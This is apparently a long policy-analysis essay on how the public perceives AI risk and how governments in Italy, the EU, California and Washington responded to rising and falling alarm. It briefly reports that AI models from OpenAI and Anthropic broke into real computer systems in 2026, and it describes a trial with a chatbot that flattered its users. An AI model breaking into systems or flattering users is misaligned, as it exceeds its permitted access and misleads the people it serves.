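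The table shows how many points higher or lower people rated each item after reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
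| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased it. In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

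One result fits the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with a corrected P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third study didn't replicate this. Its estimate was slightly positive, and the published P value implies that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. It was also the better test, because it had more participants and each rated every statement, whereas participants in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. But half the participants in the second study were British and none in the third were, so there could still be a small effect in Britain.

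Reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't seem to make people take bias or job loss much less seriously, at least in the first few minutes afterward. Months of coverage might have a larger effect. People can also rate every risk as serious on a rating scale, but the critics' complaint is about attention, which is limited.

### Legislators and funders

Attention is especially limited in institutions. A person can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but a legislature has limited time for debate and a foundation has a fixed budget. Ministers could also neglect immediate harms because company executives keep talking to them about superintelligence, even if public opinion doesn't change. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned headlines to members of the public, so their results can't show whether this happens.

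In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the institutional version of the argument into four claims. These are that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. For each claim, they ask whether the effect is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

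Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four claims. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may help with present harms but do nothing about existential ones.

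This is reasonable evidence that institutions haven't abandoned immediate harms, but weaker evidence that they haven't been distracted at all, because nobody knows how many laws on bias or fraud they would have passed without the extinction debate. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Researchers could test for distraction directly by sending different briefings to randomly chosen legislators or grant-makers and recording what they voted for or funded.

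### Which warnings people find compelling

Campaigners worry instead that talking about extinction doesn't move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

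Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and those about weapons of mass destruction were in the middle. People tended to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

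Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the extinction messages persuaded people less than the others did because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The survey didn't test any of these explanations. It could only rank the messages against each other, so the extinction messages may still have persuaded people. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the score for the whole mental health theme.

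Staff at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State conducted the survey to find ways of mobilising the public to demand regulation of AI. They regard extinction as a real possibility and weren't trying to play it down, so their motives give no obvious reason to doubt the ranking. But the survey measured what people said would move them rather than what they did. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme might therefore lead few people to write to Congress.

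The standard advice to campaigners is to make a distant risk feel personal. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two subjects other than AI risk, using an AI system that helped people write a story about their own lives. In one story, cuts to science funding delayed their medical care, and in the other, a cyberattack disabled satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, writing one made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). The effects on support for the related policy differed more. Support rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding, and the effect for science funding was not statistically significant in a comparison with people who had written about something unrelated.

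Evidence that the danger is real may matter more. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script argued that catastrophe was plausible because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced the three executives with an account of the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

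This fits Slovic's idea that people treat some accidents as signals of worse to come. But focus groups are small, and Engagious had changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The firm was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules. That effort looks less necessary because participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

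### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people before and after a Harvard event on 11 March 2026 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. None of the tests described above asked for a probability. At the event, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

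Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and the other 54, or 61%, gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could rise by 20 points when a few people moved up one range.

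An argument that works on this audience may not work on people who would not have attended. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares spoke, the typical member already thought catastrophe about as likely as not. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their median was 5%. Part of that gap may come from the wording, because people taking the Harvard survey were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

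There was also no control group. Some people may have given a higher figure because they felt it was expected, or because an hour spent thinking about any disaster makes it seem likelier. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them completed only the first survey. If sceptics were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the 89 who remained were easier to persuade than the full audience. The second survey took place the same evening, so it can't show whether the change lasted a week.

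The change depended on how much people already knew. Those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by three. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Newcomers may have had more to learn, or they may not have known the usual replies to Soares's arguments.

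An informal survey gives some support to the second explanation. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, which asked people for their probability of doom before and after they read arguments for AI risk. In the first round, each argument was followed by counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them, and many of those who lowered them said they had found the argument fairly compelling. In a larger round without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. People were not randomly assigned to the two rounds, so other differences between the rounds could have affected the results. But in the larger round, as at Harvard, well over half of the people kept their original estimate after being given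 a case for catastrophe.

### Whether precautions calm people

Reassurance can mean promising benefits or announcing precautions. Engagious tried promising benefits, with an optimistic script about health, food and economic growth. Participants didn't believe much of it, though the firm had no particular reason to make the script as persuasive as possible. Governments more often rely on precautions, hoping people will worry less once they see somebody is dealing with the problem.

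Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions against radiation from mobile phones and their masts might reduce fear by increasing trust, or might suggest that the danger was real. In their first experiment, 246 Austrians, mostly young, read a short text saying that "electrosmog" was debated and that an international commission considered current exposure limits adequate. Some read only this. Others also read that the commission recommended keeping exposure as low as possible, that many communities wanted masts kept away from schools and hospitals, or that Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in some areas.

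People who read about any one of the three precautions felt more threatened than people who read only the basic text, although the result for keeping exposure low fell just short of statistical significance. A second experiment, with 84 people, tested the precaution of involving residents in deciding where masts should go. It had no significant effect on how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health.

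The effects were small, and the texts tested more than the effect of precautions. Someone who reads that communities want masts kept away from schools learns that other people are frightened, which may be alarming in itself. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* mentions another study in which people worried more after reading any brochure about the radiation, whether or not it recommended precautions. This may explain part of Wiedemann and Schütz's result, since each precaution made the text longer, but not all of it, because their control group also read about the debate.

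Later studies found weaker effects. In 2020 Christoph Boehmert, Wiedemann and another colleague reviewed the experiments up to then. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) summarises their findings: precautionary advice slightly increased the risk people saw in phones and masts, but had no significant effect on their view of the radiation in general, and its effects on trust were inconsistent. In the 2025 paper's own experiment, with 1,448 people in Germany and Greece, the advice raised only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany.

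Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, then tested 2,169 people in the same two countries. Simple tips for reducing exposure made no significant difference to worry or trust. People who read the tips rated using a phone without precautions as more dangerous (4.26 on a seven-point scale, against 3.90), but they also felt better able to protect themselves. A third group read the tips and an explanation of the difference between precaution and prevention. The researchers had hoped the explanation would reassure this group, but its members worried more than people who had read only the basic information.

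Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from older ones because they tested a different kind of precaution. Many earlier experiments described steps taken by authorities, while theirs described steps readers could take themselves, such as using a headset. Such tips give people some control, whereas a stricter official limit reminds them that they depend on someone else's decision. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of precaution. If the explanation is right, the older and more worrying results are the better guide to AI, because people can do almost nothing at home to protect themselves from a rogue model. Compulsory testing or licensing could then increase fear even if it reduced the danger.

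That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake by the public. People may reason that a government wouldn't act without cause, and whether they are right depends on the hazard. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* points out that making people more worried is a reasonable aim for smoking, a proven danger, but a doubtful one for phone radiation. Officials who test unreleased AI models may know things that the public doesn't, so a new safety rule could be evidence of risk. Even so, a rule that a politician introduces mainly to calm people may worry them more.

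### Numbers and admitted uncertainty

Wiedemann and Schütz also varied whether the text included a sentence saying that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about current protection. The sentence made no significant difference to perceived threat, trust, or people's opinion of the science. This surprised the researchers, since uncertainty is the usual reason for taking precautions, and they wondered whether one sentence had been too weak a test.

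A larger set of experiments also suggests that officials lose little trust by admitting uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, in which some readers saw a plain figure and others saw it with a statement of uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. Most of that small loss came from vague verbal statements, and numerical ranges reduced trust very little. In 1995 Branden Johnson and Slovic had found that when an agency gave a range for a health risk, some people thought the agency more honest and some thought it less competent.

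People also misunderstand probabilities expressed in words without numbers. David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. Readers generally took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and their interpretations were more accurate when the sentences included the numbers. Similarly, when an official calls an AI disaster "very unlikely", people may assume a much higher probability than the official meant.

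These results don't apply directly to AI. Van der Bles and colleagues used figures such as unemployment, which statisticians estimate from data. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and other experts give figures many times lower. A range wide enough to cover them all might make readers doubt that anyone knows much about the risk. Even a precise number may not help much if, as Sunstein argues, people frightened of an outcome pay little attention to its probability.

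### Labels and certificates on AI

Experiments on AI itself have mostly tested labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered trial in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. They saw either no label or one of three labels of increasing severity. The mildest label, which said only that the system was AI, had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels, which disclosed the flattery or its effects, made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But people felt just as understood by the chatbot, and the labels had only a limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. A regulator who judged such labels by whether users said they trusted the chatbot would therefore overestimate how well the labels protect people.

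Labels meant to reassure have a mixed record. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which is about software that manages people's investments, cites evidence that security seals increased trust in online shops, but also a 2024 study in which certification labels for AI had no effect. The AI labels may have had no effect because labels help only when people already distrust a product, or because people didn't know what the labels certified. About 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said that certification was very important when choosing a financial adviser, but people can say they value certification and still ignore a certificate when they see one.

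There seems to be no published trial that measures how worried people are after being told that a model has passed an independent safety evaluation, or that the law now requires one. The effect would probably depend heavily on who did the evaluating. In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives accepted specific safety measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

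## What governments did as concern rose and fell

Researchers cannot experiment with how alarmed governments are, so the evidence about policy comes from individual decisions. Critics attribute some of these decisions to panic and others to complacency. To check such a claim, it helps to know what happened just before the decision, what reasons officials gave, and whether the measure stayed in place after the level of concern changed.

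### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to Italian users. Italy was the first Western country to lose access in this way, and critics still cite the episode as an example of panic.

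The Garante issued its order partly because ChatGPT had leaked data about users' conversations and subscribers' payments on 20 March, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) restates two further complaints, that ChatGPT produced false information about people and that nothing kept young children out. None of these complaints concerned uncontrollable machines. The timing does suggest alarm, since the order came eight days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, and Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, pointed out that many experts were then raising the alarm about AI. But the Garante would probably have acted without the letter, because it had already acted against Replika,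 a companion chatbot, in February.

In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order, listed in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, ask users their age, and let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had responded to the Garante's concerns.

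The block interested economists because it was sudden and affected only one country, so they could compare changes in Italy with changes elsewhere in Europe over the same days. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They reported that Italian developers' output, measured as the share who released a version of their software on a given day, fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. That share was only 2.4% to begin with, and the developers' total activity on the site didn't fall significantly.

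A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger study of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They found that the block had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, possibly because they had been losing time on its faulty code. Other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, were still available, and some Italians used virtual private networks to get round the block. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that, over its whole period, the block reduced the productivity of Italian open-source developers by 6.4%, and that productivity returned to its previous level afterwards.

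The largest estimate comes from the stock market. Jeremy Bertomeu of Washington University in St. Louis and three colleagues found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less during the block than similar European shares, according to the university's news site (WashU, 2023). A month without one chatbot seems unlikely to have done these firms that much damage. Investors may have feared a longer or wider ban, or something else may have depressed the shares. The researchers' later results are more convincing because they come from comparing Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same firms. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, report that the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buyers' and sellers'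 prices for shares widened.

Bertomeu called the block a lesson in what goes wrong when regulators skip cost-benefit analysis. But these studies measured only the costs, which were mostly small and temporary, and nobody seems to have estimated the benefits of the age checks and the right to object. The best argument that Italy over-reacted is that the Garante might have obtained the same concessions by setting a deadline and leaving the service running until then.

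In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, reports that the court examined only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. It held that the Garante had lost the power to decide the case in February 2024, when the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base. The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there. If they are right, nobody in Europe can punish it, and a case best known as an over-reaction may have ended with too little enforcement.

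### The EU AI Act, extended and then postponed

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. The proposal barely addressed general-purpose models, which can do many jobs and so have no single use to classify. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, negotiators agreed on a final text that covers them. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that these rules were a reaction to ChatGPT.

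EU member states had been discussing general-purpose AI since late 2021, and they adopted a common position that covered it on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. They had drafted the position before the release, so public alarm about ChatGPT could not have prompted it.

ChatGPT probably had more influence on what came next. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the large models behind chatbots. More than 150 executives of European companies protested that the law would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral in France. They failed, and the final text requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce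 those dangers and report serious incidents. Public attention didn't create these rules, but it may well have saved them when three of the EU's largest governments wanted to weaken them.

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. That November the Commission proposed postponing much of the rest of the Act, including the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 and would move to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, by the legal scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser in The Regulatory Review, reports that political commentators attributed the decision to pressure from the Trump administration. Campaign groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now warned that changing the Act under such pressure could expose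 Europeans to serious risks. Another reason for the proposed delay was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

The Commission proposed delaying protections against more immediate harms but left the rules on powerful models largely alone. Lobbying and unfinished standards explain this better than a change of mood. If fear of catastrophe had produced those rules and complacency had then replaced it, they should have been the first to be cut.

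Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think both sides were too sure of themselves. They recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. They expect lawmakers to make similar mistakes about AI, so they see revising a law as a normal part of regulating a new technology. This is a good defence of revision in general, but it would be a better defence of this delay if the Commission had acted on new evidence about the harms. Whether the delay is an under-reaction depends on how much harm the postponed duties would have prevented in the meantime, and neither side has offered a good estimate.

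### California's SB 1047 and the veto

In February 2024, after a year of prominent warnings, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure or help with a biological weapon, and take precautions against it. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled, and that the state attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

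Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Other critics feared it would discourage companies from releasing models that anyone could use and modify. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

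Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom (2024) agreed in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on large systems even when people used them for the most basic functions. In the terms of the break-even rule, he accepted that p × L was large but doubted e and C.

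Wiener complained, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since a badly aimed rule can do both, but Newsom's individual arguments are weak. Smaller models may be dangerous, but that is a reason to cover them as well, not to leave the largest ones uncovered. His point about basic functions overlooks that the bill dealt with the worst harm a model could do, and a model used mostly to correct spelling may still be able to help somebody attack a power grid.

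The bill's cost was a more serious question. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Suppose that this costs $5 million per model and prevents 10% of the damage from a $50 billion disaster. The bill would then break even if the probability of the disaster were 0.1%, and many people who worry about AI would put the risk well above that. But opponents were mainly worried about lost investment and abandoned projects. If those raised the cost to $500 million per model, the break-even probability would be 10%. Both cost figures are hypothetical, and the actual costs are unknown because the bill never took effect.

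Supporters of the bill blamed lobbying. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, said the veto showed the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Newsom noted in his message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he had an obvious reason to listen to them. But he also signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks within a month, which suggests he was willing to regulate the industry when he thought the harms were well understood.

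### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In July 2025 Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

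SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects some employees who warn of dangers. It omits SB 1047's requirement for an off switch and its rules on liability for harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late amendments reduced the number of employees who qualified for protection.

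The best argument for SB 53 is that it could give lawmakers better information about AI risk. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which governments that act too early may get stuck with ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what the companies say. Even if the law prevented no accidents directly, it could be valuable because better estimates of p and e would help lawmakers decide whether stronger measures were justified.

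This depends on whether officials can check in practice. Singer and colleagues say that California still needs better evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a way to handle the possibility that AI will take over AI research. They know the subject well but are not detached from it, because one has since joined Anthropic and another has joined California's emergency management office.

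People who thought SB 1047 was too burdensome can see SB 53 as a correction that kept its least burdensome useful part, while people who thought the veto was a mistake can see it as a partial repair, a year late. SB 53's first year doesn't settle which view is right. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems. A disclosure law was unlikely to prevent that, and it isn't clear that SB 1047 would have. Both companies announced the incidents, but they might have done so without a law.

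SB 53's approach has at least spread to New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as the other states with laws on frontier AI. Their laws also cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Three large states regulated catastrophic risk within about two years of the veto, so the veto did not show that American politicians were unwilling to regulate it.

### Washington changes direction in 2025

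Federal policy changed more abruptly. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies training very large models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

This followed a change of president. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which they called dangerous and an obstacle to innovation. A fall in public concern can't explain the shift, since concern in Pew's surveys hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

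Trump's allies in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after objections from governors and attorneys general of both parties. In December Trump directed federal lawyers, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser note that he justified the order on grounds of national competitiveness.

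Critics called all this complacent. Officials replied that falling behind China was the greater danger. Their argument concerns C, because it counts a possible strategic defeat among the harms of any rule that slows American companies. It is a serious argument against a strict licensing system, but a much weaker one against Biden's reporting rule, because sending test results to the government takes very little time or money.

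The administration also departed in practice from its stated opposition to regulation. By June 2026 it was strictly controlling companies through the testing programme that Dean Ball attacked as compulsory licensing.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Jacob Coxon's resignation and the company heads' call for a slowdown reached the public in September 2026. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). The next day Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) attributed their push to the alarm. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day, reported that lawmakers were far from consensus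 and that Trump still opposed regulation.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that congressional committees had passed eleven AI bills over the summer, before the warnings. By 17 September, none had reached the House floor.

Trump acted sooner, announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names its leaders as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

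In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These statements are consistent if he wants officials to make demands of companies case by case but doesn't want Congress to write them into law.

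The task force may be more than a symbolic gesture, despite its dramatic name. It gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). How much this matters will depend on whether the auditors can examine unreleased models, and on what happens if they find something wrong. The task force could also disappear as quickly as Biden's order did, because the next president can abolish it without asking Congress.

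### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December, three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in who tests the models and how much the government can require.

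| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (discussion draft) | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet federal safety standards | The government must approve each advanced model before release | No binding federal safety standards |
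| Pace of development | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow | No limits | No limits |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and it could in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of it would not take effect for 18 months. If models keep improving at their current pace, the first rules could apply to systems very different from those the drafters had in mind.

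The FRONTIER Act shows how far the debate moved in a few months. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original in July, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original bill set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. None of the three bills now proposed would override stronger state laws. But Obernolte has not formally backed the revised version, and Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three.

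That makes the bills hard to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help bring the bills to a vote, but Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Hashim thinks the proposals are a very good sign because politicians have moved from saying that something must be done to proposing what to do. That is progress for people who want regulation, but the proposals are still a long way from becoming law, as the eleven bills of the summer show.

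### Sued for slowing down and for carrying on

While Congress debated, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI down, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

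On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued for the opposite reason, asking a court in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the non-profits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited warnings by the companies' own executives about the threat to humanity.

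The first case faces a high legal bar. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs in such cases to allege facts that point to an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. American antitrust law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a policy. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to publish guidance.

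Even if both cases fail, they make it riskier for executives to speak openly. The non-profits could use an executive's warning of catastrophe as evidence, and the subscribers could use a proposal that everyone slow down. Company lawyers will probably advise executives to say less. If executives follow that advice, the public will hear fewer warnings from some of the people who know most about unreleased models, and it could mistake their silence for reassurance.

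### How much alarm explains

Public alarm is neither necessary nor sufficient for regulation. California passed SB 53 in 2025, when the most powerful speakers were talking about opportunity, and the Garante and the EU's member states started work before the public was paying much attention. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Wiener's office cited polls showing overwhelming public support for it.

Elections explain the largest change, the federal shift in 2025. They may also help explain Trump's move towards guardrails in the weeks before the November 2026 midterms, since his voters were worried about AI too. The warnings, the summer's break-ins and the election campaign came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. The Super Intelligence Force is still the clearest case of a measure following alarm, because Trump announced it less than three weeks after speaking of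 a "hoax".

Lobbying seems to affect what a law contains more than whether lawmakers take up the subject. It is the most likely reason SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, and it nearly removed the binding rules for general-purpose models from the EU's AI Act. The industry is divided. In 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

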